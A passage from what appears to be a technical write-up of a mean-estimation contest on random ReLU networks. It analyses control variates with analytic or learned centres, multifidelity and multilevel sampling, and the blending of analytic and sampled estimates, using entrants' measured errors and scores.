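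Sobol points match the moments closely but not exactly. *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* used cross-fitting and Sobol points, and is the source of the linear control mentioned earlier, whose gain fell from 1.42 to 1.04. The 1.42 is close to what the measured linear shares allow. The 1.04 gain almost disappears if fitting adds 3% to the compute. According to the write-up, another entrant, hyojun_kwon, independently found the same overlap between the linear control and Sobol points.

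kaileh57 proved that polynomial controls up to degree 5 have no effect on the complete Kerdock set in any orientation. *A technique census of Phase 1* lists the exceptions to the theorem. One is a control centred on its mean under the normal distribution instead of its mean on the sphere. For example, every Kerdock point has squared length 255.5, while the mean squared length under the normal distribution is 256. The difference is the same in every sample, so a control based on it would only add bias. The theorem also doesn't cover schemes that reweight the points, or controls based on activations inside the network.

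Input polynomials could help only from degree 6 upward. kaileh57 calculates that degree 6 accounts for 13.93% of the Kerdock set's remaining error, so removing all of that part would give a gain of 1.16. But there are about 4 × 10¹¹ independent polynomials of this degree on the sphere. kaileh57 tried 128 of them. They explained only 0.235% of the error, even in an oracle test, and added 4.05% to the compute.

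A control can also make an evenly spread sampler worse. Such a sampler integrates part of f exactly, and only the rest contributes to the error. Hickernell and colleagues point out that the control must therefore correlate with f on that remaining part, which can require a completely different coefficient. Their example is a sawtooth on the interval from 0 to 1. It has 50 teeth, falls with slope −1 within each tooth and jumps up between them, so that overall it rises like x. With independent samples, subtracting x reduces the variance by a factor of 625. With one random sample in each tooth, only the slope within a tooth matters. Subtracting x changes this slope from −1 to −2, which doubles the typical error, while adding x removes the error entirely. (The paper says that the variance doubles, but a doubled slope quadruples it.)

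Hickernell and colleagues suggest finding the right coefficient by running several independent randomizations of the point set and regressing their averages of f on their averages of h. Ordinary regression on the individual points instead estimates the coefficient for independent sampling. They suggest that J + 5 randomizations might be enough for J controls. With 256 linear controls, that is 261 randomizations. The contest budget would allow only about 250 points in each, which is probably too few for the point set to keep its advantage. Six randomizations are enough if each output has a single control whose coefficients are already computed from the weights.

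Kiraz tried this last kind of control on a lattice of 20,000 points, using the first layer and average slopes. The MSE rose slightly, from 1.062 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.083 × 10⁻⁶, and the score worsened by 2.6%. Kiraz suggests that the lattice had already captured most of the useful first-layer structure and that the approximate slopes cancelled the remaining benefit. Another possible explanation, illustrated by the sawtooth example, is that average slopes approximate the best coefficients for independent inputs, not for a lattice. The difference is small, though, and comes from one graded run of each version.

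### Learned controls

*Neural Control Variates for Monte Carlo Variance Reduction* (Wan, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network as the function Φ in Stein's identity, so the control has mean zero whatever the network's weights. This control is more flexible than linear and quadratic controls, which are the special cases where Φ is constant and linear, respectively. Training minimizes the average of (f + g)² over a set of samples, where g is the control.

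With few samples, this objective leads to severe overfitting. A flexible network can drive the objective to zero by making g equal to −f at every training point. This cancels the mean of f on the training points, but g has mean zero over the full distribution and cannot cancel it there, so g performs badly on new samples. Wan and colleagues add a trainable constant to absorb the mean, and a penalty on the size of g. In a test with 500 training samples in ten dimensions, the versions without the constant stopped reducing the variance on new samples as the mean of f reached about its standard deviation. In a 256 × 32 network the mean is about five times the standard deviation, so the constant would be essential there.

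The gains can be large on suitable problems. Oh (2025), in *Control variates with neural networks*, applied the method to a quantum field theory on a 20 × 20 grid. At strong coupling a linear control barely helped, but a small network with five hidden layers of four neurons, trained on 10,000 samples, reduced the standard deviation by a factor in the hundreds. The construction used the theory's symmetries, such as its invariance when the whole grid is shifted, and random weight matrices have no comparable symmetry among their inputs.

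Regression-adjusted controls are an alternative to those built from Stein's identity. The method fits any model f̂ to half of the samples, uses the other half to estimate the average of f − f̂, and adds the mean of f̂. This can improve on the 1/√N rate if f is smooth enough. For a function with s derivatives in d dimensions, the fit typically has an error of order N^(−s/d), which multiplies the usual sampling error. A ReLU network with 256 inputs has one derivative almost everywhere, so at N = 65,000 the factor is 65,000^(−1/256), or 0.96. This is a worst case over all functions of that smoothness. A particular network may be easier to fit, but the worst-case result gives no reason to expect a faster rate.

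In theory, the control can improve the convergence rate only if f also has no rare extreme values, because the fit is likely to miss them. When f does have such values, plain sampling with the largest values truncated achieves the best possible rate. Random networks meet the condition fairly well. In trim_qewas, the most extreme 1% of outputs account for 10.3% of the variance, compared with 8.4% for a normal distribution. The main obstacles are therefore the kinks and the number of dimensions.

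The compute needed for training is another problem. In Oh's application, one trained control can improve many measurements of the same theory, and Oh shortens the training for each measurement by starting from the network trained for a neighbouring one. The contest, however, draws new weights for every network. When trim_qewas ran ten networks on the same 60 sets of inputs, the correlation between the errors of different networks was 0.01 ± 0.15, so a control fitted to one network would probably be useless for the next. Even 10,000 training samples would take about 15% of the contest's budget, not counting the training itself.

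Training a model on many networks in advance would avoid this overhead, but attempts so far have done poorly. trim_qewas trained a model on 48 networks to predict the error of a simple analytic estimate from the weights. On 12 new networks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.001 with the true error. *Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means* describes a more successful corrector. It reduced the MSE of a better analytic estimate by a factor of 2.3 on new networks, but would have needed a factor of about 17 to match the lattice sampler.

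A model fitted to activations deeper in the network can predict the output much better, but its mean has no exact formula. trim_qewas tried surrogates that start from the activations halfway through the network and estimated their means by sampling. At equal compute, between 4,000 and 200,000 samples, the resulting estimates had 1.07 to 2.41 times the error of plain sampling.

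## An analytic estimate as the mean of a control variate

Activations deep in a network would make excellent control variates, but there is no formula for their exact means. An analytic estimate can supply approximate means. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), by the Phase 1 entrant hyojun_kwon, reports that at the output of a 256 × 32 network the analytic estimate has about five times the MSE of ordinary sampling with several thousand inputs. The estimate is much more accurate in the earlier layers because fewer approximation errors have built up. So hyojun_kwon and two other entrants used it as the mean of a control variate at a middle layer and estimated the output by sampling.

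### The correction step by step

The sampler runs N inputs through the network as usual and records the activations at a chosen layer k as well as at the output. The program then does the following:

1. Average the sampled activations at layer k. This gives a vector h̄ₖ with one entry per neuron.
2. Compute an analytic estimate aₖ of the same means from the weights.
3. Take the gap, h̄ₖ − aₖ.
4. Multiply the gap by a matrix T, which predicts how far a shift in the means at layer k moves each output mean.
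5. Subtract a fraction γ of the result from the sampled output mean f̄.

The final estimate is f̄ − γ·T(h̄ₖ − aₖ). If aₖ were exact, the difference h̄ₖ − aₖ would be only sampling error, and applying T to it would predict the resulting error in the output. Sampling the activations at layer k takes no extra forward passes, since every input already passes through that layer.

One way to get T is to regress the sampled outputs on the sampled activations at layer k. With 256 correlated activations, ordinary least squares can produce large and unstable coefficients, so entrants used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. In hyojun_kwon's program, the regression and correction took 5.6% of total compute.

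The other way is to carry the gap through the remaining weight matrices, replacing each ReLU with its average slope, as with the linear controls in the previous section. Here the average slope is the fraction of samples in which the neuron was on. Since the gap is a single vector, this takes less compute than one forward pass.

### What a wrong centre costs

With a single control h, let the centre be θ + b, where θ is the true mean of h and b is the error. The estimate is then

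f̄ − β·(h̄ − θ) + β·b.

The first two terms are the ordinary control variate estimate, which is unbiased for a fixed β. The last term is a constant, so it leaves the variance unchanged and adds β²b² to the MSE:

MSE = [Var(f) − 2β·Cov(f, h) + β²·Var(h)] / N + β²b².

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best coefficient,

β = Cov(f, h) / (Var(h) + N·b²),

and the lowest MSE is

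(V/N)·[1 − ρ²/(1 + q)], with q = N·b²/Var(h).

Here q is the squared error of the centre divided by the variance of the sampled mean h̄. As N grows, the variance of h̄ falls but the centre's error does not, so q grows and the best coefficient shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that f and h both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The ordinary coefficient is then 0.9.

| Samples | Squared error of centre | Best β | Gain at best β | Gain at β = 0.9 |
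|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.009 | 1.008 | 0.012 |

A centre with a squared error of 10⁻⁴ is as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples of h. At that sample count, the ordinary coefficient doesn't reduce the MSE, because the added bias cancels the saving in variance. Halving the coefficient still reduces the MSE by a factor of 1.7. With a million samples and the same centre, even the best coefficient reduces the MSE by less than 1%, and the ordinary coefficient makes it 81 times as large as with plain sampling. In general, the ordinary coefficient helps only if the centre is more accurate than the sample mean of h.

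The best β never increases the MSE, but finding it requires b², which a program cannot observe for a new network. Entrants therefore tuned the fraction γ on other networks, whose true means they had measured with long sampling runs.

The same calculation gives a quick test of whether a biased method is worth trying. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the entrant violeta calculated that a 3.2% reduction in variance can offset a squared bias of at most 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ at full budget. One of violeta's candidates reduced the variance to 0.564 of its former value, but its squared bias was 2,000 times the most that its variance reduction could offset.

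Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, derives the result for a whole layer. The best fraction to subtract is

γ = S / (V_ctrl + B),

where S is the covariance between the carried sampling error and the output error, V_ctrl is the variance of the carried sampling error, and B is the squared error of the centre after T has carried it to the output. A more accurate centre is therefore no help if T amplifies the errors that remain. This happened when hyojun_kwon replaced the centre with one from a learned model. The new centre's error was 23% smaller, but after regression had carried it to the output it was 11% larger, and the final MSE did not improve.

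### The trade-off over depth

trim_qewas's regressions showed that later layers predict the output better. In an oracle test by hyojun_kwon, a control variate at the penultimate layer, centred on its true mean, reduced the variance by a factor of 110.

However, the analytic means get less accurate with depth. hyojun_kwon found that an error in the mean entering a layer leaves it at about the same size, so each layer's new errors add to the old ones. A control at the penultimate layer, centred on its analytic mean, gave a worse estimate than plain sampling. The first layer's mean is exact, but a control there had a gain of only about 1.2.

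Liston measured both effects on 30 networks of shape 256 × 32, using a sampler with already whitened inputs. Without a control, the sampler's MSE was 1.928 × 10⁻⁶. The last two columns are calculated from the others and assume that both versions subtracted the same fraction of the gap. All values are in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Control layer | MSE, analytic centre | MSE, nearly exact centre | Variance removed | Squared bias added |
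|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.785 | 1.565 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 18 | 1.845 | 1.359 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 1.896 | 1.056 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

From layer 13 to layer 24, the variance removed rises by a factor of 2.4, but the squared bias rises by a factor of 3.8 and cancels almost all the benefit. With the nearly exact centre, the control at layer 24 reduced the MSE by 45%.

The best layer therefore depends on how good the centre is. To measure this, hyojun_kwon moved the analytic means part of the way towards the true ones. The best control layer was around 10 to 12 with the full error, 16 to 20 with half of it, and 28 with a quarter. Halving the error also reduced the final MSE by more than 40%. These figures may be optimistic because the test shrank every part of the error equally, whereas a real improvement can leave the harmful parts in place, as happened with the learned centre.

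### A control at layer 6

hyojun_kwon's submission 326024 uses 6,000 Latin hypercube inputs and a control at layer 6. Its analytic calculation tracks the means, all the covariances and the skewness of each neuron, and adds a correction to the means that hyojun_kwon fitted beforehand on other networks. The program fits the ridge regression on half of the samples, which saves compute and raises the MSE by only about 0.9%. It subtracts 80% of the predicted error, then averages the result with the analytic estimate of the output, which gets a small weight.

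To measure the gain without overfitting, hyojun_kwon fitted the regression on half of the samples and corrected the average of the other half. The control reduced the error by a factor of 2.39. The test held out samples rather than whole networks, so it shows that the regression coefficients carry over to new inputs. The complete program had a graded MSE of 2.57 × 10⁻⁶. Given the output variance of 0.0405 measured earlier for this network shape, 6,000 plain samples would have an MSE of 6.75 × 10⁻⁶, 2.6 times as high.

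In the complete program, using layer 8 instead of layer 6 raised the error by 1.9%, and using layer 10 raised it by 5.7%. At layer 6, replacing the estimated mean with the true mean would have reduced the error by only 11%, so the main limit there is how well the layer predicts the output. The control explained between 64% and 78% of the output variance, depending on the network, which caps the gain at a factor of 2.8 to 4.5.

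hyojun_kwon tried several ways to get more from the control:

- **Several layers at once.** Using layers 4 and 8 together lowered the error by only 1.3%.
- **Products of activations.** With exact means, a quadratic control would have had a gain 1.2 to 1.4 times that of a linear one in deep layers. But the mean of a product is a second moment, which the analytic calculation estimates less accurately, and with those estimates the quadratic control did worse at every layer.
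- **A different layer for each network.** A rule for choosing the layer lowered the error by 4% on the ten networks used to tune it. On 20 new networks it raised the error by about 10%, and on 30 others it made almost no difference.

The control also removes some of the same variance as evenly spread inputs. Latin hypercube sampling had a gain of about 1.4 on its own, but when hyojun_kwon switched between it and independent inputs in the complete program, the error changed by 1.4%, which was not statistically significant.

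More samples do not help this entry's score. Let v/N be the variance left after the correction, d² the squared bias, F the compute for the analytic calculation and c the compute per sample. Above the 10% floor, the score is

(v/N + d²)·(F + c·N) / B,

where B is the budget. Liston shows that this is lowest at N = √(v·F / (d²·c)). hyojun_kwon ran between 6,000 and 40,000 samples and estimated d² at about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which implies a v of about 0.008. If the analytic calculation takes about 3 billion FLOPs, as its share of the total suggests, the best N is around 2,800. That is below the floor, so the entry should use about a tenth of the budget. It used 11.3%.

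### A learned centre at layer 22

Liston's submission 327723 places the control much deeper and uses a small recurrent neural network to improve the centre. The analytic calculation tracks the means, the covariances and some third- and fourth-order cumulants through layer 18. For layers 19 to 22, it switches to a version that needs less compute. The recurrent network, which has 51,842 parameters, goes through the layers in order, predicts the error of each neuron's analytic mean, and passes its corrections to the next layer through the weight matrix.

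Liston trained it on thousands of random networks, using 320,000 forward passes through each network to estimate the true means. The contest counts only the compute an entry uses while it runs, so it excludes this training. Attempts to predict the error of the final analytic estimate had mostly failed, but this model's task is easier because it only has to improve an intermediate mean that sampling will also correct.

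The sampler uses 6,000 to 8,600 whitened, paired inputs with exact first-layer means. The program takes the gap at layer 22, carries it through the weights to the output, and subtracts 60% of it. The graded MSE was 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ at 10.95% of the budget.

In a later test on 20 networks, Liston ran a simplified version of the program with and without the learned correction, trying three values of γ each time. The table gives the lowest MSE found.

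| Samples | No layer-22 control | Analytic centre | Learned centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁷ (γ = 0.10) | 4.54 × 10⁻⁷ (γ = 0.55) |
| 60,000 | 3.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.18 × 10⁻⁷ (γ = 0) | 2.57 × 10⁻⁷ (γ = 0.40) |

The learned correction reduced the best MSE by 17% at 30,000 samples and 19% at 60,000. *Phase 1 Write Up*, Liston's forum summary, calls these rough numbers because the test had so few networks.

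The results also fit the formula for the best coefficient. For the analytic centre, a parabola through the three tested values puts the best γ at about 0.095 with 30,000 samples and 0.048 with 60,000. The formula predicts this halving when the bias is much larger than the sampling error. The curvature of the parabola measures V_ctrl + B, and it is about a tenth as large with the learned centre as with the analytic one. If most of the reduction is in B, the learned centre's typical error is roughly a third of the analytic centre's. In hyojun_kwon's experiment, the best layer for an error of that size would be between 16 and 28, a range that includes Liston's choice of 22.

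Liston deliberately left the gap between the sampled and analytic means out of the recurrent network's inputs, because a model that copied it would move the centre to the sampled mean and leave nothing to subtract. The network's weakness is that five of its 16 inputs per neuron still reveal some of the same sampling error, because they compare the analytic variances and cumulants with those of the current samples. In a test on 48 networks with eight sets of samples each, fluctuations in the learned correction had a correlation of 0.885 with the error of the sampled means at layer 22. The gap between the sampled and analytic means explained 66.9% of the variance of the output error before the correction and only 42.5% after it. Replacing each correction with its average over the eight sets reduced the MSE by a further 22.6%, but a contest entry could not make that many runs.

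Replacing an earlier control with the layer-22 control reduced the MSE by 22.5% but improved Liston's score by only 1.3%, because the extra analytic work raised compute from 10.0% to 12.7% of the budget. In an earlier version with a control at layer 8, a more accurate analytic centre reduced the MSE by 29.5% but made the score 16.6% worse.

### A control for fixed directions

In submission 327950, Team Puffi applied the idea to the full set of 66,048 Kerdock directions. The set's average at each layer differs somewhat from the true mean, and the differences at layers 9 and 32 are related because the same directions pass through both. kaileh57's theorem on polynomial controls does not apply here, because activations inside the network also contain higher-degree terms.

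The centre comes from an analytic calculation that stops at layer 9. It tracks means, covariances and some higher cumulants, using 90 coefficients that the team fitted in advance on development networks. At layer 9, its MSE was about half that of cumulant propagation with K = 3. The program fits a ridge regression on 18,432 of the directions and subtracts 75% of the predicted error.

On 50 networks, the control reduced the MSE by 17.6% (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%), from 3.11 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.56 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate improved on 34 networks and got worse on the other 16. Team Puffi had used these networks during development, so the improvement on new ones could be smaller.

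A reduction of 17.6% is a gain of only 1.21, about half of hyojun_kwon's 2.39. One likely reason is that the Kerdock set has already removed the low-degree errors that early layers predict best. Another is that the set has 11 times as many points, which makes its sampled means more accurate, so the centre needs to be more accurate too. The regression on individual points may also give the wrong coefficients, as in Hickernell and colleagues' sawtooth example.

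The table compares the three graded entries. The last row compares each entry's MSE with that of the same number of plain samples, assuming an output variance of 0.0405. This comparison includes the benefits of both the better inputs and the control.

| | hyojun_kwon | Liston | Team Puffi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control layer | 6 | 22 | 9 |
| Inputs | 6,000 | 6,000–8,600 | 66,048 |
| Fraction subtracted | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
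| Graded MSE | 2.57 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.89 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of budget | 11.3% | 10.95% | 48% |
| Score | 2.90 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gain over plain samples | 2.6 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.2 |

Team Puffi has the best score of the three, but the control variate accounts for only a small part of that. Without the 17.6% reduction it gives, the score would still be around 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

### Estimating the centre from extra cheap samples

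Sampling can also supply the centre, and then the estimate stays unbiased. Researchers who work with expensive simulations often have a cheaper, less accurate model g of the same system. They run both models on N inputs and the cheap one alone on further inputs, for M in total. The estimate is

f̄_N − β·(ḡ_N − ḡ_M),

where the subscripts give the number of inputs in each average. The two averages of g have the same expectation, so their difference is zero on average even though the true mean of g is unknown. This is multifidelity Monte Carlo. Approximate control variates are the broader family of methods that estimate the mean of a control from extra samples, often with several cheap models at once.

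With the best β, which is again Cov(f, g)/Var(g), the variance is

V·[(1 − ρ²)/N + ρ²/M].

The second term arises because the mean is unknown. It replaces the β²b² that an incorrect analytic mean would add and, unlike β²b², shrinks as M grows.

If one run of g takes a fraction w of the compute of one run of f, the total compute is N + w·M, measured in runs of f. At the best split between N and M, variance times compute is (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w)² times that of plain sampling. With a correlation ρ of 0.9, this is a 3.6-fold reduction if g takes a hundredth of the compute of f, and a 1.9-fold reduction if it takes a tenth. Knowing the mean of g exactly would give a 5.3-fold reduction.

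Multilevel Monte Carlo uses a whole series of models g₀, g₁, … of increasing accuracy and writes the target as a sum of differences:

E[f] = E[g₀] + E[g₁ − g₀] + … + E[f − g_L].

Multilevel Monte Carlo estimates each term with separate samples, most of them at the levels that need the least compute. This works well for differential equations, because a coarse grid and a fine grid give nearly the same answer for the same random input. The difference between the two answers therefore has little variance, and a few runs on the fine grid are enough to estimate its mean.

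Both methods need the correlations or variances to divide the compute well. These usually have to come from a pilot run, which uses part of the budget. In the contest, every network would need its own pilot.

### Whether a cheaper network could supply the centre

The simplest low-compute model of a network is its own first k layers. Extra inputs can stop at layer k, which takes a fraction r = k/32 of a full forward pass. hyojun_kwon tested this with one set of samples for the centre and a separate set for the correction. The gain was 1.37 at layer 2, 1.11 at layer 8 and 0.84 at layer 28. The analytic centre had a gain of 2.05 at layer 8.

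Using two separate sets wastes some compute, because the full forward passes also produce activations at layer k. If the centre includes these as well, variance times compute becomes

(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − r)) + ρ√r)²

times that of plain sampling, where ρ² is the share of the output variance that layer k explains. This is below 1 whenever ρ² and r differ, but extra partial passes are useful only if ρ² is greater than r. In other words, the layer must explain a larger share of the variance than its share of the compute. If hyojun_kwon's gains follow the formula for separate sets, the three layers explain about 55%, 73% and 97% of the variance. Reusing the samples would then raise the gains to about 1.44, 1.29 and 1.04.

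At layer 8 this is still well below the analytic centre's 2.05, but it does not shrink as the number of samples grows. If the 2.05 applies to 6,000 samples, the formula for a wrong centre suggests that the unbiased version would catch up at around 30,000.

Evenly spread inputs make partial passes less useful. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that kaileh57 tried partial passes with the Kerdock set and found that the correlation rose more slowly with depth than the compute did. This is probably because the set already removes much of the error that the early layers could have predicted.

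A separate surrogate network did worse. hyojun_kwon built one by replacing each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which takes less compute to multiply by. The surrogate's activations had correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 with the true ones after one layer, but only 0.06 to 0.21 at the output. Even if running the surrogate took no compute, a correlation of 0.21 would give a gain of at most 1.05. To gain anything, the surrogate would have to take less than about 1.1% of the real network's compute, and a rank-2 approximation already takes 1.6%. Random weight matrices are especially hard to compress this way because no small group of directions dominates them.

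hyojun_kwon also built a multilevel estimator with the analytic calculation as its cheapest level. Each level samples the first k layers and calculates the rest analytically from the sampled moments, so k = 0 is the pure analytic estimate and k = 32 is plain sampling. Choosing levels at random and reweighting the differences makes the result unbiased, but its variance was 18 to 25 times that of plain sampling at equal compute. The bias hardly fell until the sampled part reached beyond layer 12, and most of it remained until about layer 24, so the estimator often had to sample most of the network. The analytic layers also passed on the sampling noise from the earlier layers almost undiminished, so the cheap levels were nearly as noisy as full forward passes.

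## Averaging, splicing and routing between analytic and sampled parts

The control variates in the previous section correct the sampled output through a middle layer. A simpler hybrid estimates the output means both analytically and by sampling, then takes a weighted average. Other hybrids divide the network, sampling some layers or neurons and calculating the rest analytically.

### The best weight for two estimates

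Suppose that the sampled estimate is unbiased and has variance v, and that the analytic estimate is off by a fixed amount b. An average that gives weight w to the analytic estimate then has bias w·b and variance (1 − w)²·v, so

MSE = w²·b² + (1 − w)²·v.

This is lowest at

w = v / (v + b²), where MSE = v·b² / (v + b²) = (1 − w)·v.

The best weight therefore equals the fraction by which averaging reduces the sampler's MSE. If the two estimates are equally accurate, each gets half the weight and the MSE halves.

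With N independent samples, v = V/N and the lowest MSE becomes V/(N + V/b²). The analytic estimate therefore reduces the error as much as V/b² extra samples would. That number does not depend on N, so the weight of the analytic estimate falls towards zero as N grows.

The table applies this to covariance propagation and plain sampling at the network shapes used in the three contest rounds. The MSEs of covariance propagation come from AIcrowd, from Phase 1 entrant radiant-allomancer's write-up *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), and from *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*. The other columns follow from the formulas, with output variances of 0.17, 0.0405 and about 0.07.

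| Width × depth | MSE of covariance propagation | Worth in plain samples | Best weight with 6,500 samples | Best weight with 65,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 8 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,600 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 256 × 32 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 480 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 1,024 × 16 | 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 17,000 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

Averaging therefore helps most when the sampler has a small budget and the network is wide. The scoring rule also favours small sample counts. Above the floor, the score of the average is proportional to N/(N + V/b²), which rises with N, so the best entry stops at a tenth of the budget. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that when trim_qe was refitted for 64 times the budget, the analytic part of its average got a weight of zero.

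On 256 × 32 networks, averaging is worthwhile only with a much better analytic estimate, such as the one trim_qewas had. *Everything we measured on the White-Box ARC Estimation Challenge* describes that entry as an analytic estimate based on means and covariances, averaged with a small Monte Carlo run. It scored 1.855 × 10⁻⁷, 3.5 times better than the grader's plain sampling reference of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. According to the census, amalgonim estimated that an analytic estimate with an MSE of about 10⁻⁶ would improve a good sampler's score by a factor of 3 to 5. The formula gives a similar factor. A sampler 1.755 times as efficient as plain sampling, like amalgonim's, has an MSE of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ at a tenth of the budget, and averaging it with that analytic estimate would divide its MSE by about 4.6.

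### A blend on 1,024 × 16 networks

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* gives a weight of 0.75 to covariance propagation and 0.25 to the whitened, antithetic sampler described earlier. The entrant fixed these weights before the full test on 100 networks. Covariance propagation alone had an MSE of 4.05 × 10⁻⁶, the sampler alone 1.07 × 10⁻⁵, and the blend 3.04 × 10⁻⁶. Adding the sampler therefore improved the result even though its MSE was 2.65 times that of covariance propagation. Both covariance propagation and the blend stayed below the 10% compute floor, where the score is a tenth of the MSE, so blending reduced both MSE and score by 24.85%. The score fell from 4.05 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.04 × 10⁻⁷, and the graded score was 3.00 × 10⁻⁷.

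For these two errors, the formula gives a best weight of 0.73 and a reduction of 27%. The measured reduction is slightly smaller because the errors had a correlation of 0.038. This small correlation could be due to chance, since the errors of different outputs in one network tend to move together. Including it makes the best weight 0.734, which would have lowered the MSE by only 0.12% compared with the weight of 0.75 that was used.

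Much of the benefit depends on the compute floor. Adding the sampler raised compute from 2.4% to 9.3% of the budget, an increase the scoring rule doesn't penalize. Without the floor, the blend's MSE times compute would have been three times that of covariance propagation alone.

More flexible weights seem to add little. Choosing the best weight for each network, which requires the true means, lowered the MSE by another 1.7%. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, instead split the estimate by direction on 256 × 32 networks, where the variation entering the last ReLU lies mostly in about five directions. One method estimated these leading directions and the other estimated the rest. On 50 networks, every such split was at least 8% worse than sampling alone. The remaining directions contain only about 1.7% of the sampling error, so even a perfect analytic estimate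 there would gain only about 2%.

This rules out an all-or-nothing split, but not averaging the two estimates within the leading directions. In the first leading direction, the analytic error was 1.3 times the sampling error. If the two errors were independent, averaging could reduce the error in that direction by around 40%, although the analytic estimate would take extra compute.

### Sampling all but the last layer

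An analytic estimate accumulates errors over many layers, so it seems natural to sample most of the network and calculate only the end analytically. radiant-allomancer's entry runs about 5,500 lattice points through the first 31 layers of a 256 × 32 network and records the mean and covariance of the layer-31 activations. It uses the last weight matrix to convert these into the mean m and standard deviation s of each output neuron's input. It then applies the ReLU mean formula to m and s to get the neuron's mean output, instead of averaging sampled outputs.

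The sampled moments are noisy, so before the last step the program also moves them towards analytic estimates, by 5% for the means and 10% for the covariances. Moving the means by 40% raised the MSE to 1.57 × 10⁻⁵. The analytic calculation's error accounts for most of this, since the averaging formula multiplies its MSE of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ by 0.4², which gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Two further terms allow for values that aren't quite normal. If g is the skewness of the value entering the neuron and α = m/s, the first term is −(s·g/6)·α·φ(α). The second uses the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Computing g by propagating each neuron's own skewness through the layers loses about 98% of it, because most of the skewness comes from combinations of different neurons. Measuring g from the samples lowered the MSE by 8%.

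With all these parts and a correction fitted in advance, the entry had an MSE of 4.21 × 10⁻⁶. The same number of plain samples would give about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the gain is 1.75. amalgonim's lattice had a gain of 1.73 without an analytic last layer. radiant-allomancer claims a 6.3-fold improvement over plain sampling, but assumes a plain-sampling score of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times the grader's reference. radiant-allomancer's official score after regrading is 4.98 × 10⁻⁷, which is only 1.3 times better than that reference and worse than the 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ of Kiraz's lattice.

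Henry tested the analytic last layer in isolation on 100 networks with 8,192 Sobol points. Replacing the plain average of the outputs with the ReLU formula made the MSE 1.35 times as large and reduced the error on only one network. Adding the skewness and kurtosis terms lowered the ratio to 1.007, which is still slightly worse than the plain average.

Using the formula at the last layer can remove only about 1% of the output variance, because in trim_qewas's regressions a linear function of the activations just before the output explained the other 99%. An error in the sampled means of those activations therefore passes almost unchanged into the result, whether the program averages the outputs or uses the formula. The formula also adds a bias. Henry found that it has an MSE of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ even when it starts from the true mean and covariance. The 35% loss in the Sobol test amounts to about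 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so this bias accounts for nearly all of it.

radiant-allomancer also measured the bias, by running an earlier version of the entry with about twice the samples. The MSE fell only from 4.73 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.73 × 10⁻⁶, when pure sampling error would have roughly halved. If the variance falls as 1/N, 59% of the original MSE is squared bias. If it falls as 1/N², the share is 73%. Lattices on these networks converge at close to 1/N, so the lower figure is more realistic. The last-layer formula is probably not the only cause. If that version still moved the means 10% towards the analytic ones, as the tuning history suggests, this alone added about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

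### Bias floors and how much bias a method can afford

An analytic step in the first layer has a very different effect. The entrant violeta used a sampler whose main analytic correction is there and measured its error on about 100 networks at four sample counts, from about 4,000 to 32,000. According to the census, the fit

MSE = F + c·N^(−α)

gave α = 1.04, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.24. The floor F was below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and consistent with zero.

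The fit has three parameters and only four points, and when only the first three points were fitted, the conclusion about the floor depended on the form of the curve. A floor of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ would also be more than half the MSE of the Kerdock entries. The result is still far below the roughly 10⁻⁶ of a Gaussian last layer.

The bias floor depends on which layers use the approximation. The ReLU formula is exact in the first layer, but in later layers it leaves an error that more samples cannot remove. Under the contest's rules, only a method with such a floor needs to stop at a tenth of the budget to get its best score.

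violeta's test for biased methods, mentioned in the previous section, works as follows. Suppose that a sampler has an MSE of M at the planned sample count, and that a change removes a fraction r of its variance but adds a squared bias of b². At equal compute, the change helps only if

b² < r·M.

violeta's limit of 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ for a 3.2% saving corresponds to an M of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ at full budget. At a tenth of the budget M would be ten times as large, and so would the allowance. For Henry's sampler, M was about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, so a 1% saving could pay for a squared bias of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. The Gaussian last layer adds over 30 times that.

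Measuring b² requires some care. If R independent runs have an average MSE of M₁, and the average of their estimates has an MSE of M_R, then M₁ = b² + σ² and M_R = b² + σ²/R, where σ² is the variance of one run. Hence

b² = (R·M_R − M₁) / (R − 1).

violeta had used M₃ itself as the squared bias in tests with three runs. This leaves a third of the variance in the figure, and it had reversed the verdict on at least one idea.

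### Routing neurons by how often they are on

Analytic estimates can also save compute without entering the final average. The program can skip a neuron that is off for nearly every input, and it can treat one that is on for nearly every input as linear, because the ReLU rarely changes anything. Only the remaining neurons need the full calculation.

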